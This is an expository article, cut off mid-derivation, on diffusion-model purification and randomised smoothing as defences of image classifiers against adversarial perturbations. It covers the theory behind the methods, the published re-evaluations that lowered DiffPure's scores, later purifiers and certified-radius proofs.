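# Diffusion-model purification for certified adversarial robustness: how it works, what it guarantees and what it costs

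## Background: adversarial perturbations, robustness guarantees and diffusion models

Diffusion-model purification defends image classifiers against deliberate alterations that are too slight for a person to notice but often cause a classifier to return a wrong label. The defence adds enough random noise to every incoming image to mask such an alteration, then uses a diffusion model (the kind of generative model behind many image generators) to remove the noise before classification. Combining this with randomised smoothing, a statistical technique that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, can also yield a proof that no alteration below a stated size changes the answer.

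### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, chosen to make a classifier $f$ err. The attacker looks for a $\delta$ with $f(x+\delta)\neq y$, where $y$ is the true label, subject to a limit on the size of $\delta$. This limit approximates the requirement that a picture of a cat still show a cat after the change, which is harder to state mathematically. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, or ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes that researchers usually shrink or crop to 224 × 224.

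Two measures of size are common. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, produces a perturbation with an l-infinity norm of 0.031 and an l2 norm of about 1.7. An l2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.009 to every value (a little over two brightness levels) or a change of 0.5 to a single value. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the same l2 budget, spread evenly, allows a change of a third of one brightness level to each value.

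So a proof for an l2 radius of 0.5 covers only a small part of the l-infinity perturbations of size 0.031. Even so, perturbations within that radius often reduce the accuracy of modern undefended classifiers to near 0%, according to *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022).

### Attacks, broken defences and proofs

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the whole defended system classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried so far, so an untried attack could lower it.

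The standard attack searches for a small change to the image that makes the classifier fail. An attacker with full access to the network computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel value (the gradient), moves the image a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back inside the size limit if necessary, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A defence can defeat this search by spoiling the gradient, but the harmful perturbations still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Using adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the size limits that the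 defences' designers had set. One of the six randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Similar episodes came before and after that one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner broke in earlier work, and thirteen more defences from 2018 to 2020 that were broken later. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Position* (2025) observes that each defence answers a particular attack. This is part of the problem, because an attacker needs only one route that the designer left open. The designer has to show that no such route exists, which a finite list of failed attacks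 cannot do.

Adversarial training has held up better than most other uncertified defences. At each training step, the designer searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most and trains the classifier on the perturbed image. The best-known version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues at an l-infinity size of 0.031. However, training on one kind of perturbation gives only limited protection against others.

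A certificate supports a claim of robustness with a proof rather than a list of failed attacks. The certified radius of an input is the l2 distance within which the system's prediction provably stays constant. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. For a given system and radius, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound. Better attacks can reduce only the upper bound, provided the proof is sound and the attacker stays within the radius.

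*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* objects to certificates from randomised smoothing because the certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations that people already cannot see, and because the method needs a lot of computation.

### What a diffusion model computes

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it as a pair of processes: a fixed forward process that gradually turns data into noise, and a second process that runs the other way through the same intermediate distributions. Only the second needs learning. The forward process has a closed form,

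$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with an independent standard normal draw for each pixel value, and $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Pixel values usually run from −1 to 1 here, so distances are twice as long as on the scale from 0 to 1. Because the formula jumps straight to any step $t$, nobody has to add the noise bit by bit.

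*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses a schedule of 1,000 steps, with the symbol $\bar\alpha_t$ for the $\alpha_t$ used here. At step 250, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.52, which gives the image and the noise almost equal weights of 0.72 and 0.69. At step 1,000, the weight of the image is about 0.006.

Training is a guessing exercise. The trainer picks an image, a step and some noise at random, forms $x_t$, and adjusts a network $\epsilon_\theta$ so that it predicts the noise from $x_t$ and $t$, with the squared error as the loss:

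$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 .$$

Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image. The forward formula ties together $x$, $x_t$ and $\epsilon$; the system has $x_t$ in hand and the network supplies a guess at $\epsilon$, so some algebra gives

$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

This is the one-shot estimate of the clean image, and it takes one forward pass through the diffusion model. Any error in the predicted noise reappears in $\hat x$, multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$. Under the schedule above, that factor is about 1 at step 250 and over 150 at the final step.

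To generate pictures, people normally use the slower reverse process, which goes back one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big)+\sigma_t z,\qquad \beta_t=1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}} .$$

Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ is its size at that step (the last step adds none). Up to scaling, the large bracket is a weighted average of the current noisy image and the one-shot estimate, so each step moves the image slightly towards that estimate and then adds a little noise back. Applied to pure noise, 1,000 such steps produce a new image. If the forward process has instead taken a real photograph to step $t$, the reverse process needs $t$ steps and produces an image whose similarity to the photograph depends on $t$. When Ho and colleagues held $x_t$ fixed and ran the reverse process from it several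 times, small values of $t$ preserved everything except fine detail, while large values preserved only the large-scale features. A purifier therefore has to keep $t$ small, because at large values the label itself may change.

### The score, and two ways back

The same network provides another useful quantity. Write $p_t$ for the probability density of images after noising to step $t$. The gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla\log p_t(x)$, has the name "score", and it points in the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises the density fastest. Up to scale, the score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed:

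$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}} .$$

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the steps shrink until time is continuous. For the forward process above, with noise arriving at a rate $\beta(t)$, the way back is then a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x+2\nabla\log p_t(x)\big]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w .$$

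Time runs backwards, so $dt$ is negative and the first term pushes the image along the score, towards more probable images. The second term, in which $\bar w$ is Brownian motion, keeps shaking it. Song and colleagues also derive a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), which drops the shaking and halves the push:

$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x+\nabla\log p_t(x)\big]dt .$$

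With an exact score, the SDE and the ODE give the same distribution of images at every time $t$. From a single noisy image, however, the SDE produces a different picture on each run, while the ODE always produces the same one. The ODE also works with coarse numerical solvers, which let Song and colleagues cut the number of network evaluations by over 90% without affecting the visual quality of the samples.

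### Posterior mean and posterior sample

Many clean images could have led to the same noisy image $x_t$, and the posterior distribution describes how probable each one is given $x_t$. A denoiser can return either the posterior mean, which is the average of these clean images weighted by their probability, or a posterior sample, which is one clean image drawn at random from the distribution.

Milanfar and Delbracio (2024), in *Denoising*, give the standard proof that the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. They also give Tweedie's formula, which expresses the mean through the score. For the forward process used here, it reads

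$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid x_t]=\frac{x_t+(1-\alpha_t)\nabla\log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

Substituting the network's approximation of the score into this expression gives exactly the one-shot estimate. A perfectly trained network therefore returns the posterior mean in one evaluation. With the same network, the stochastic reverse process returns a posterior sample when run from $x_t$ with small enough steps. The ODE maps each noisy input to a single fixed image, which is not a posterior sample and not necessarily the posterior mean, although its outputs over many noisy inputs have the right distribution.

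Suppose that a pixel in the clean image was either black (0) or white (1), and that the noise has left the two equally probable. The posterior mean is 0.5, a grey that the pixel never was, while a posterior sample is black or white but wrong half the time. Over whole images, the averaging causes blur, which gets worse as the noise grows, and Milanfar and Delbracio recommend sampling where sharpness matters. However, given the noisy image, the sample and the true image are independent draws from the same distribution, so the sample's expected squared error is exactly twice that of the mean. Either the mean or a sample might lead to better classification, and only experiments can determine which.

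### Purifiers before diffusion models

A purifier is a model that processes an input before classification to remove adversarial perturbations. Before diffusion, researchers built purifiers from most of the generative models available. Defense-GAN replaced the input with a nearby output of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that is trained to detect its fakes. PixelDefend used an autoregressive model, which generates an image one pixel at a time, to look for a more probable image close to the input. Others used energy-based models, which assign each image a plausibility value, and changed the input in small noisy steps to make it more plausible. The first two were among the ICLR defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked. PixelDefend's designers had claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought it too hard to compute gradients through their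 purifier. Because a purifier's output resembles its input, Athalye and colleagues ran the purifier normally but treated it as the identity function when computing gradients, and accuracy dropped to 9%. Against Defense-GAN, on the easier MNIST set of handwritten digits, the same method succeeded only 45% of the time, but they also found adversarial images among the GAN's own outputs, which a perfect version of the purifier would have left unchanged. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), who introduced the diffusion-based purifier DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, blame the weak record on the generative models of the time, citing GANs that cover only part of the data, the poor samples of energy-based models and a lack of randomness. Diffusion models improve on all three, but they do not by themselves make a purifier easier to test, since random noise and long chains of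 network evaluations are both on Athalye and colleagues' list of things that obscure gradients.

### Three quantities to trade

Certified purification involves a trade-off between certified accuracy, clean accuracy and computation. Carlini and colleagues assembled a CIFAR-10 system from ready-made parts, including a classifier that reached 97.9% clean accuracy on its own. With the diffusion model in front and the vote over noisy copies, clean accuracy was 88.1%, and certified accuracy was 76.7% at radius 0.25 and 63.0% at radius 0.5. Certifying at radius 1.0 required more noise, which reduced clean accuracy to 77.0%, and certified accuracy was 32.1%. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of one small image, which takes about two minutes at the 825 images per second they measured on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

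## Purifying an image with a diffusion model, and testing the result by attack

DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, cleans an image once and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It takes no vote over noisy copies and provides no certificate, so researchers have to attack it to measure its robustness. Most later diffusion purifiers are modifications of DiffPure. Published robustness scores for DiffPure on the same CIFAR-10 task range from 81% down to 47%, depending on the attack.

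### Noise, denoise, classify

The defender first chooses a depth $t^*$, a fraction of the full forward process, so $t^*=0.1$ is step 100 of 1,000. The forward formula takes an image $x_a$, which may or may not contain a perturbation, directly to that depth. A numerical solver then runs the reverse SDE from $t^*$ back to zero, with one network evaluation per step, and a classifier labels the resulting image. Both networks are off-the-shelf and neither was trained on adversarial images, so the defence, unlike adversarial training, does not favour one kind of perturbation.

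At $t^*=0.1$, the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise a weight of 0.32. For pixels between 0 and 1, this amounts to noise with a standard deviation of 0.17, more than five times the largest change that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows to any one value. The noise must be large enough to mask the perturbation but small enough to preserve the label. Nie and colleagues proved one theorem about each requirement.

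### What the theorems prove

One theorem concerns whole populations of images. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to depth $t$, and $q_t$ the same for adversarial images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p\log(p/q)$, measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart, and it is zero only when they are identical. Noise can only reduce it:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0,$$

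with equality only when the two distributions already coincide. Near the end of the forward process both are almost pure Gaussian noise, so a large enough $t^*$ makes the divergence small. A reverse process that turns noised clean images back into clean images should then do nearly the same for noised adversarial ones.

However, $t^*=0.1$ is far from the end of the process, and the theorem does not give the size of the divergence there. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, argue that the two noised populations still differ noticeably at the depths a purifier can use. For a single image, the noised copies of $x$ and $x+\delta$ form two Gaussian clouds with centres $\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,\|\delta\|$ apart and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}$ in every direction. A perturbation of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of 3.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, which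 puts the centres about ten standard deviations apart. The noise is much larger than the change in each pixel, but the changes add up over 3,072 values, so the two clouds hardly overlap.

The theorem also does not guarantee that purification preserves an image's label. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a distribution that has two peaks, at 1 and −1. After noising, a point from one peak can follow the reverse process to the other, where it is a good sample from the clean distribution but belongs to the wrong class.

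The other theorem bounds the distance between the clean image $x$ and the purified image $\hat x$. If the length of the network's score never exceeds $C_s/2$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\eta+\gamma(t^*)\,C_s,\qquad \gamma(t^*)=\int_0^{t^*}\tfrac12\beta(s)\,ds,$$

where $C_\eta=\sqrt{2d+4\sqrt{d\log(1/\eta)}+4\log(1/\eta)}$ and $d$ is the number of pixel values. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which is the argument for keeping it small.

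This bound is very loose. For CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$ and a probability of 95%, the middle term alone is about 27, compared with 3.5 for the perturbation. Li and colleagues point out that the bound is also always larger than $\|\delta\|$, so it can never show that purification removed any of the perturbation. Since a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ was enough to change the label, knowing that the purified image lies within some greater distance of the clean image does not guarantee that it gets the correct label.

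In practice, purification moves attacked images farther from the clean originals. Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked CIFAR-10 images, purified them and measured their l2 distance to the originals. With pixels between 0 and 1, the distance rose from about 1.1 before purification to about 3.1 after it. It also rose when they skipped the forward noise and ran only the reverse process. The set of purified images as a whole moved closer to the set of clean images, as expected from the KL theorem, according to a standard statistic for comparing image sets. But this did little to help individual images, since the sampler that brought the two sets closest together was the least robust of those tested.

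### The original scores

To get a gradient, an attacker has to differentiate through a hundred or so network evaluations, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second SDE in the opposite direction and needs only a constant amount of memory. They averaged the gradients over 20 random runs of the purifier, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and used them in AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Because the attack took so much computation, they ran it on only 512 test images.

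With $t^*=0.1$ and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier (a residual network with 28 layers, ten times the usual width), they reported 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% empirical robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.2% robust accuracy. For l2 perturbations of up to 0.5, they reduced $t^*$ to 0.075 and reported 91.0% clean and 78.6% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with $t^*=0.15$, a ResNet-50 classifier and perturbations of up to 4/255, they reported 67.8% clean and 40.9% robust accuracy, compared with 37.9% robust accuracy for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

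DiffPure's advantage was much larger against types of perturbation not used in adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks kept 19.2% accuracy against l2 perturbations of size 1, and 4.8% against an attack that slightly bends the image. DiffPure, unchanged between attacks, scored 70.9% and 55.0%.

In a 2022 side experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced the stochastic reverse process with the deterministic ODE, keeping the same diffusion model and the same $t^*$. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, while robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but the result is equally consistent with randomness having made the attack less effective.

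### Better gradients, lower scores

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method was giving inaccurate gradients. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. They replaced it with ordinary backpropagation, through the whole purifier where memory allowed and otherwise through a shortened version that removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps. They also tried plain projected gradient descent (PGD), the basic step-by-step search, with 200 iterations and 20 noise draws per iteration.

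DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% under PGD with adjoint gradients, but fell to 46.8% when PGD used backpropagation instead. AutoAttack, the standard battery of attacks, lowered accuracy only to 63.6% with backpropagation, so it was a weaker test of this defence than the simpler PGD. Nie and colleagues had found that purification improves an adversarially trained classifier, but Lee and Kim measured 69.0% accuracy under attack for such a classifier on its own and 58.2% with a purifier in front of it.

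Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, blamed the length of the chain. A few hundred passes through a network with tens of layers add up to thousands of layers, over which gradients tend to vanish or explode. Their attack adds a second objective at intermediate points of the purification, so that some of the signal travels a shorter path, and it recomputes the chain in segments to save memory. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 40.9% to 28.1% on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

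Li and colleagues used PGD with exact gradients through the full purifier, again with 200 iterations and 20 draws, and repeated the attack three times on 512 images. They tested the larger WideResNet-70-16, so their result belongs beside the other figures for that network:

| Evaluation of DiffPure (CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255) | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 70.6% | 71.3% |
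| Lee and Kim | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Li and colleagues | – | 45.8% |

Three teams using different methods thus measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at about 46%. Adversarially trained networks of the same two designs keep roughly 63% to 67% accuracy under AutoAttack, so DiffPure went from five points ahead of them to well behind on the l-infinity benchmark.

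The results for l2 perturbations of size 0.5 are less clear. Lee and Kim measured 79.5%, no lower than the original score, while Kang and colleagues got the same classifier down to 64.1%. An empirical score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so in principle the lower figure is the better estimate. However, all the scores that Kang and colleagues give for DiffPure under their own attack are whole multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of about 64 images. The standard error would then be around six percentage points, which is probably too small to explain the whole gap but is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

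### Randomness and the single trial

The purifier's randomness is part of the explanation, along with inaccurate gradients. The purifier draws new noise on every run, so the gradient from one run is for a slightly different function from the one applied on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several draws, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of draws.

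Randomness also makes individual results hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues treat the classification of an attacked image as a biased coin toss, so one wrong answer does not mean the image is usually misclassified. An attack that stops at the first error may stop at a perturbation that worked only by chance. They therefore keep optimising the perturbation for every image until the attack ends, even if the classifier has already got that image wrong.

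Testing each image only once can also overstate robustness. Suppose an attacked image gets the right label in nine draws out of ten. In a test with one purification per image, it will probably count as a success for the defence, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one error. Whether that matters depends on the application, since one error is enough to get past an upload filter but not to mislead a camera that averages over many frames. Robust accuracy should therefore be reported with the number of attempts it assumes, which is one for most of the figures above.

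The defender can also purify the image several times and combine the classifier's answers. Lee and Kim found that, at a depth of 200 steps, 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.2 points and barely changed robust accuracy.

### Steering the result towards the input

Because purification moves an image away from its original, an obvious remedy is to pull it back. In GDMP, a guided purifier from 2022, each reverse step includes a push that reduces the distance between the current image and the input. The measure of distance can be the mean squared error or SSIM, an index of structural similarity. Under the weaker test that its designers used, which treats the purifier as the identity when computing gradients, guidance seemed harmless. Lee and Kim repeated the comparison with proper gradients:

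| Guidance (CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, identity gradients | Robust accuracy, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

SSIM guidance raises clean accuracy by six points but gives up most of the robustness. The weaker test misses this loss because the three versions perform almost identically under it. Under attack, the guidance steers the purifier toward the adversarial image, and Nguyen and colleagues observe that the purifier then rebuilds the perturbation it was meant to remove. Schemes guided by a classifier's prediction have a similar weakness, because a fooled classifier steers the image further into the wrong class. Guidance can also cause problems for certificates, as the next section explains.

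Purifiers without a diffusion model did no better in the same tests. DISCO, which predicts clean pixel values with a small network, fell from 47.2% to zero. SODEF, which adds a stabilising layer to an already robust classifier, scored 49.3%, below the 53.7% the classifier scored without that layer.

### Fixing the seed

Liu and Wei tried to find out how much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. They fixed the seeds, the starting values that determine a computer's random numbers, for both the forward and the reverse process, so that the attacker optimised against exactly the noise used in the test.

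On CIFAR-10, at a depth of 100 steps and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD dropped from 71.9% with fresh noise to 23.7% without it, while clean accuracy stayed at 86%. An undefended classifier has almost no accuracy under such an attack, so the 23.7% is roughly what the purifier contributes without its randomness. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% at 4/255, but this is much weaker evidence because full gradients could not be computed and had to be approximated.

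Liu and Wei also measured how the purifier changes the neighbourhood of an image. With free noise, purified versions of one image scatter widely, and the noise affects the output about 170 times as much as changes to the input do. With the noise fixed, the neighbourhood contracts. Randomly perturbed images that started at an average distance of 1.0 from their centre ended at 0.24. They argue that this compression is the real source of robustness, since a smaller neighbourhood is less likely to cross a decision boundary. Across samplers and depths, the compression rate predicted fixed-seed accuracy well. Increasing DiffPure's depth from 100 to 200 steps tightened the neighbourhoods and raised fixed-seed accuracy from 23.7% to 39.5%.

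The factor of about four, however, applies to random perturbations. They report that adversarial perturbations shrank by only 20% on images where the attack failed, and by about 1% where it succeeded. The attack finds the directions in which the purifier does not compress, so average compression over random directions is a useful correlate of robustness but does not guarantee it.

Liu and Wei consider this a fair way to test a defence that includes randomness by design, because an attack with EOT optimises against an average over noise draws and then faces one specific draw. They regard that as an attack on the wrong target, and they report a correlation of only 0.17 between EOT perturbations and those for a specific seed. But an attacker who cannot predict the noise has no better target than the average, so the mismatch is a difficulty the attacker really faces, not a defect of testing with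 EOT. Their transfer experiment supports this objection. Perturbations made for one seed left accuracy at 77.4% under another seed, which is the kind of protection that randomness is meant to add.

The two kinds of test do fit together. Let $c(x+\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if the system classifies the perturbed image correctly under noise $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows the noise can choose a different $\delta$ for each $\xi$, while an attacker who does not must settle on one $\delta$ for all of them. Therefore

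$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\min_\delta c(x+\delta,\xi)\Big]\;\le\;\min_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[c(x+\delta,\xi)\big].$$

The left side shows accuracy with known seeds, and the right side shows accuracy with fresh noise and a single attempt. If the attacks were perfect, accuracy with a fixed seed would be a lower bound on the randomised system's accuracy. So DiffPure's true accuracy under attack at a depth of 100 steps probably lies between about 24% and 46%. The lower figure is uncertain, because PGD may miss some perturbations that work against a known seed, and the experiments differ in their details.

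Which figure matters more depends on how people deploy the system. If an engineer fixes the seed so that the same photograph always gets the same label, the 24% applies to any attacker who can learn or reproduce the seed. If the noise is unpredictable for every query and each attacker gets few attempts, the higher figure is the closer estimate. A fixed-seed score is therefore worth requesting alongside the EOT score for any proposed randomised purifier.

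### Purifiers since the re-evaluations

Several groups have since tried to recover some of the lost robustness. Lee and Kim purify each image eight times, adding less noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and combine ten such runs. In their own PGD test, this method reached 55.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, nine points above DiffPure. On ImageNet it reached 42.2%, against 38.7% for DiffPure and 39.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

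Li and colleagues instead retrain the diffusion model for the job. DiffPure relies on noised adversarial images looking like noised clean ones. Their adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) drops that assumption and learns a path from the noised adversarial image to the clean one. During training, the network receives

$$x_t^{d}=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_{t^*}(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_{t^*})}\,\delta$$

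and has to estimate the clean image $x$. At $t=t^*$ the last term equals $\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,\delta$, so the input is an ordinary noised adversarial image. At $t=0$ the term vanishes. The perturbations come from a short attack on the classifier, whose weights stay frozen, and the fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

They also prove that the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss, so zero loss would mean perfect recovery. This is a better kind of bound than DiffPure's, but the loss cannot reach zero because even the posterior mean has some error.

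The measured gains are modest. All the defences in this comparison use WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10. The purifiers faced PGD with EOT, and the adversarially trained network, whose training covered only l-infinity perturbations, faced AutoAttack:

| Defence | Clean | l-infinity 8/255 | l1 12 | l2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure with guidance | 93.2% | 22.1% | 28.7% | 35.7% |
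| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The standard deviations are about two points, so ADBM's improvement over DiffPure is fairly convincing for l-infinity and l1 but could be chance for l2. Both methods differ more from adversarially trained models, which are much more robust to the perturbations they were trained on and much less robust to the others. The re-evaluations therefore support the original argument for purification, that it does not specialise in one kind of attack, more than they support the original scores.

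Purifiers also do well against attackers who can only query the system or transfer perturbations from another model. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy at 93.9% on clean images and an average of 92.2% under four such attacks. The best adversarially trained network averaged 81.4% under the same attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues go in the opposite direction from guidance. Their purifier, NADD, uses much more noise than DiffPure, both at the start and during the reverse process, and then has to stop the image from drifting into another class. It does this by pulling the image towards a random point near the input:

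$$\bar x=x_a+r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad r\sim\mathcal U[\kappa_{\min},\kappa_{\max}],\quad v\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The target thus lies in a ring around the input. It is near enough to keep the content, and the designers hope it is far enough away not to recreate the perturbation. The pull weakens during the reverse process and stops before the end. A newer type of diffusion model shortens the chain to 29 steps on ImageNet, which makes the purifier much faster and lets an evaluator compute full gradients.

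They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training, 2.07 points above the previous best. Their classifier is the mid-sized ResNet-50, so the result is weak evidence of how purification compares with larger adversarially trained networks. Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack to be a weaker test of a randomised purifier than PGD. The margin implies a previous best of 42.16%, almost identical to the 42.15% that Lee and Kim measured with PGD. If that is the baseline, the margin compares results from different attacks.

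The theory behind the ring is also thin. With high probability, the purified image stays within $\kappa_{\max}$ of the input. For the inner edge, the proven probability is only $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi}N)$ for $N$ steps, or 0.7% at 29 steps. The proof also requires $\kappa_{\min}$ to be below 0.007, whereas a perturbation of 4/255 on an ImageNet image can have an l2 norm of about 7. The evidence for NADD is therefore its test scores. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that more noise helps by misleading attacks that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, part of the 44% may disappear when the attacker knows the seed, which a fixed-seed test of NADD could check.

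### Why a score cannot settle the matter

More noise and a longer chain may make a purifier more robust, but they certainly make its gradients harder to compute. Both effects raise the score, so a higher score may not mean a more robust purifier. Liu and Wei ran into this problem even with the noise fixed. At a depth of 300 steps, the version without forward noise scored slightly higher than its compression rate predicted. They suspected faulty gradients and therefore did not investigate greater depths.

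Adding iterations or noise draws to an attack helps only up to a point. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of noise draws and, separately, the number of iterations, DiffPure's robust accuracy stayed at 45.6% and 46.2% respectively. Lee and Kim had also used 200 iterations and 20 draws on the same network, but their attack left its robust accuracy at 51.1%. The difference came from how the attackers computed gradients, which more iterations would not have revealed.

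The 46% figure has held up against two quite different attacks, which is decent evidence that it holds for those attacks and similar ones. It is still an upper bound, measured at one budget on a few hundred images, and nobody knows how far below it the true value lies.

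## Certifying a purifier with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which testing with attacks cannot provide. The defender makes thousands of noisy copies of an image, purifies and classifies each one, and uses the vote count to calculate a radius within which no perturbation can change the winning label. DiffPure already adds noise, denoises and classifies, so certifying it only requires counting the votes and applying the radius formula. If a purifier also uses the original image while denoising, the radius from this formula can be wrong.

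### The theorem

Write $f$ for the base classifier, which labels each noisy copy, and $g$ for the smoothed classifier, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big[f(x+\sigma\epsilon)=c\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with an l2 norm below

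$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, which must be the same for every input. $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the winning label $c_A$, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other single label. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 becomes about 2.

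Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, the winning label gets 80% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%. Then $R=0.25\times(0.84+1.28)$, or about 0.53. A higher noise level increases $R$ directly, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

For a fixed perturbation $\delta$, the noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud around $x$, and those of $x+\delta$ form a cloud of the same shape around $x+\delta$. The defender knows only that $f$ returns $c_A$ on a share $p_A$ of the cloud around $x$. A proof must therefore cover the worst classifier consistent with this, which is the one that returns $c_A$ as rarely as possible around $x+\delta$.

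To build that classifier, compare the densities of the two clouds at a point $z$:

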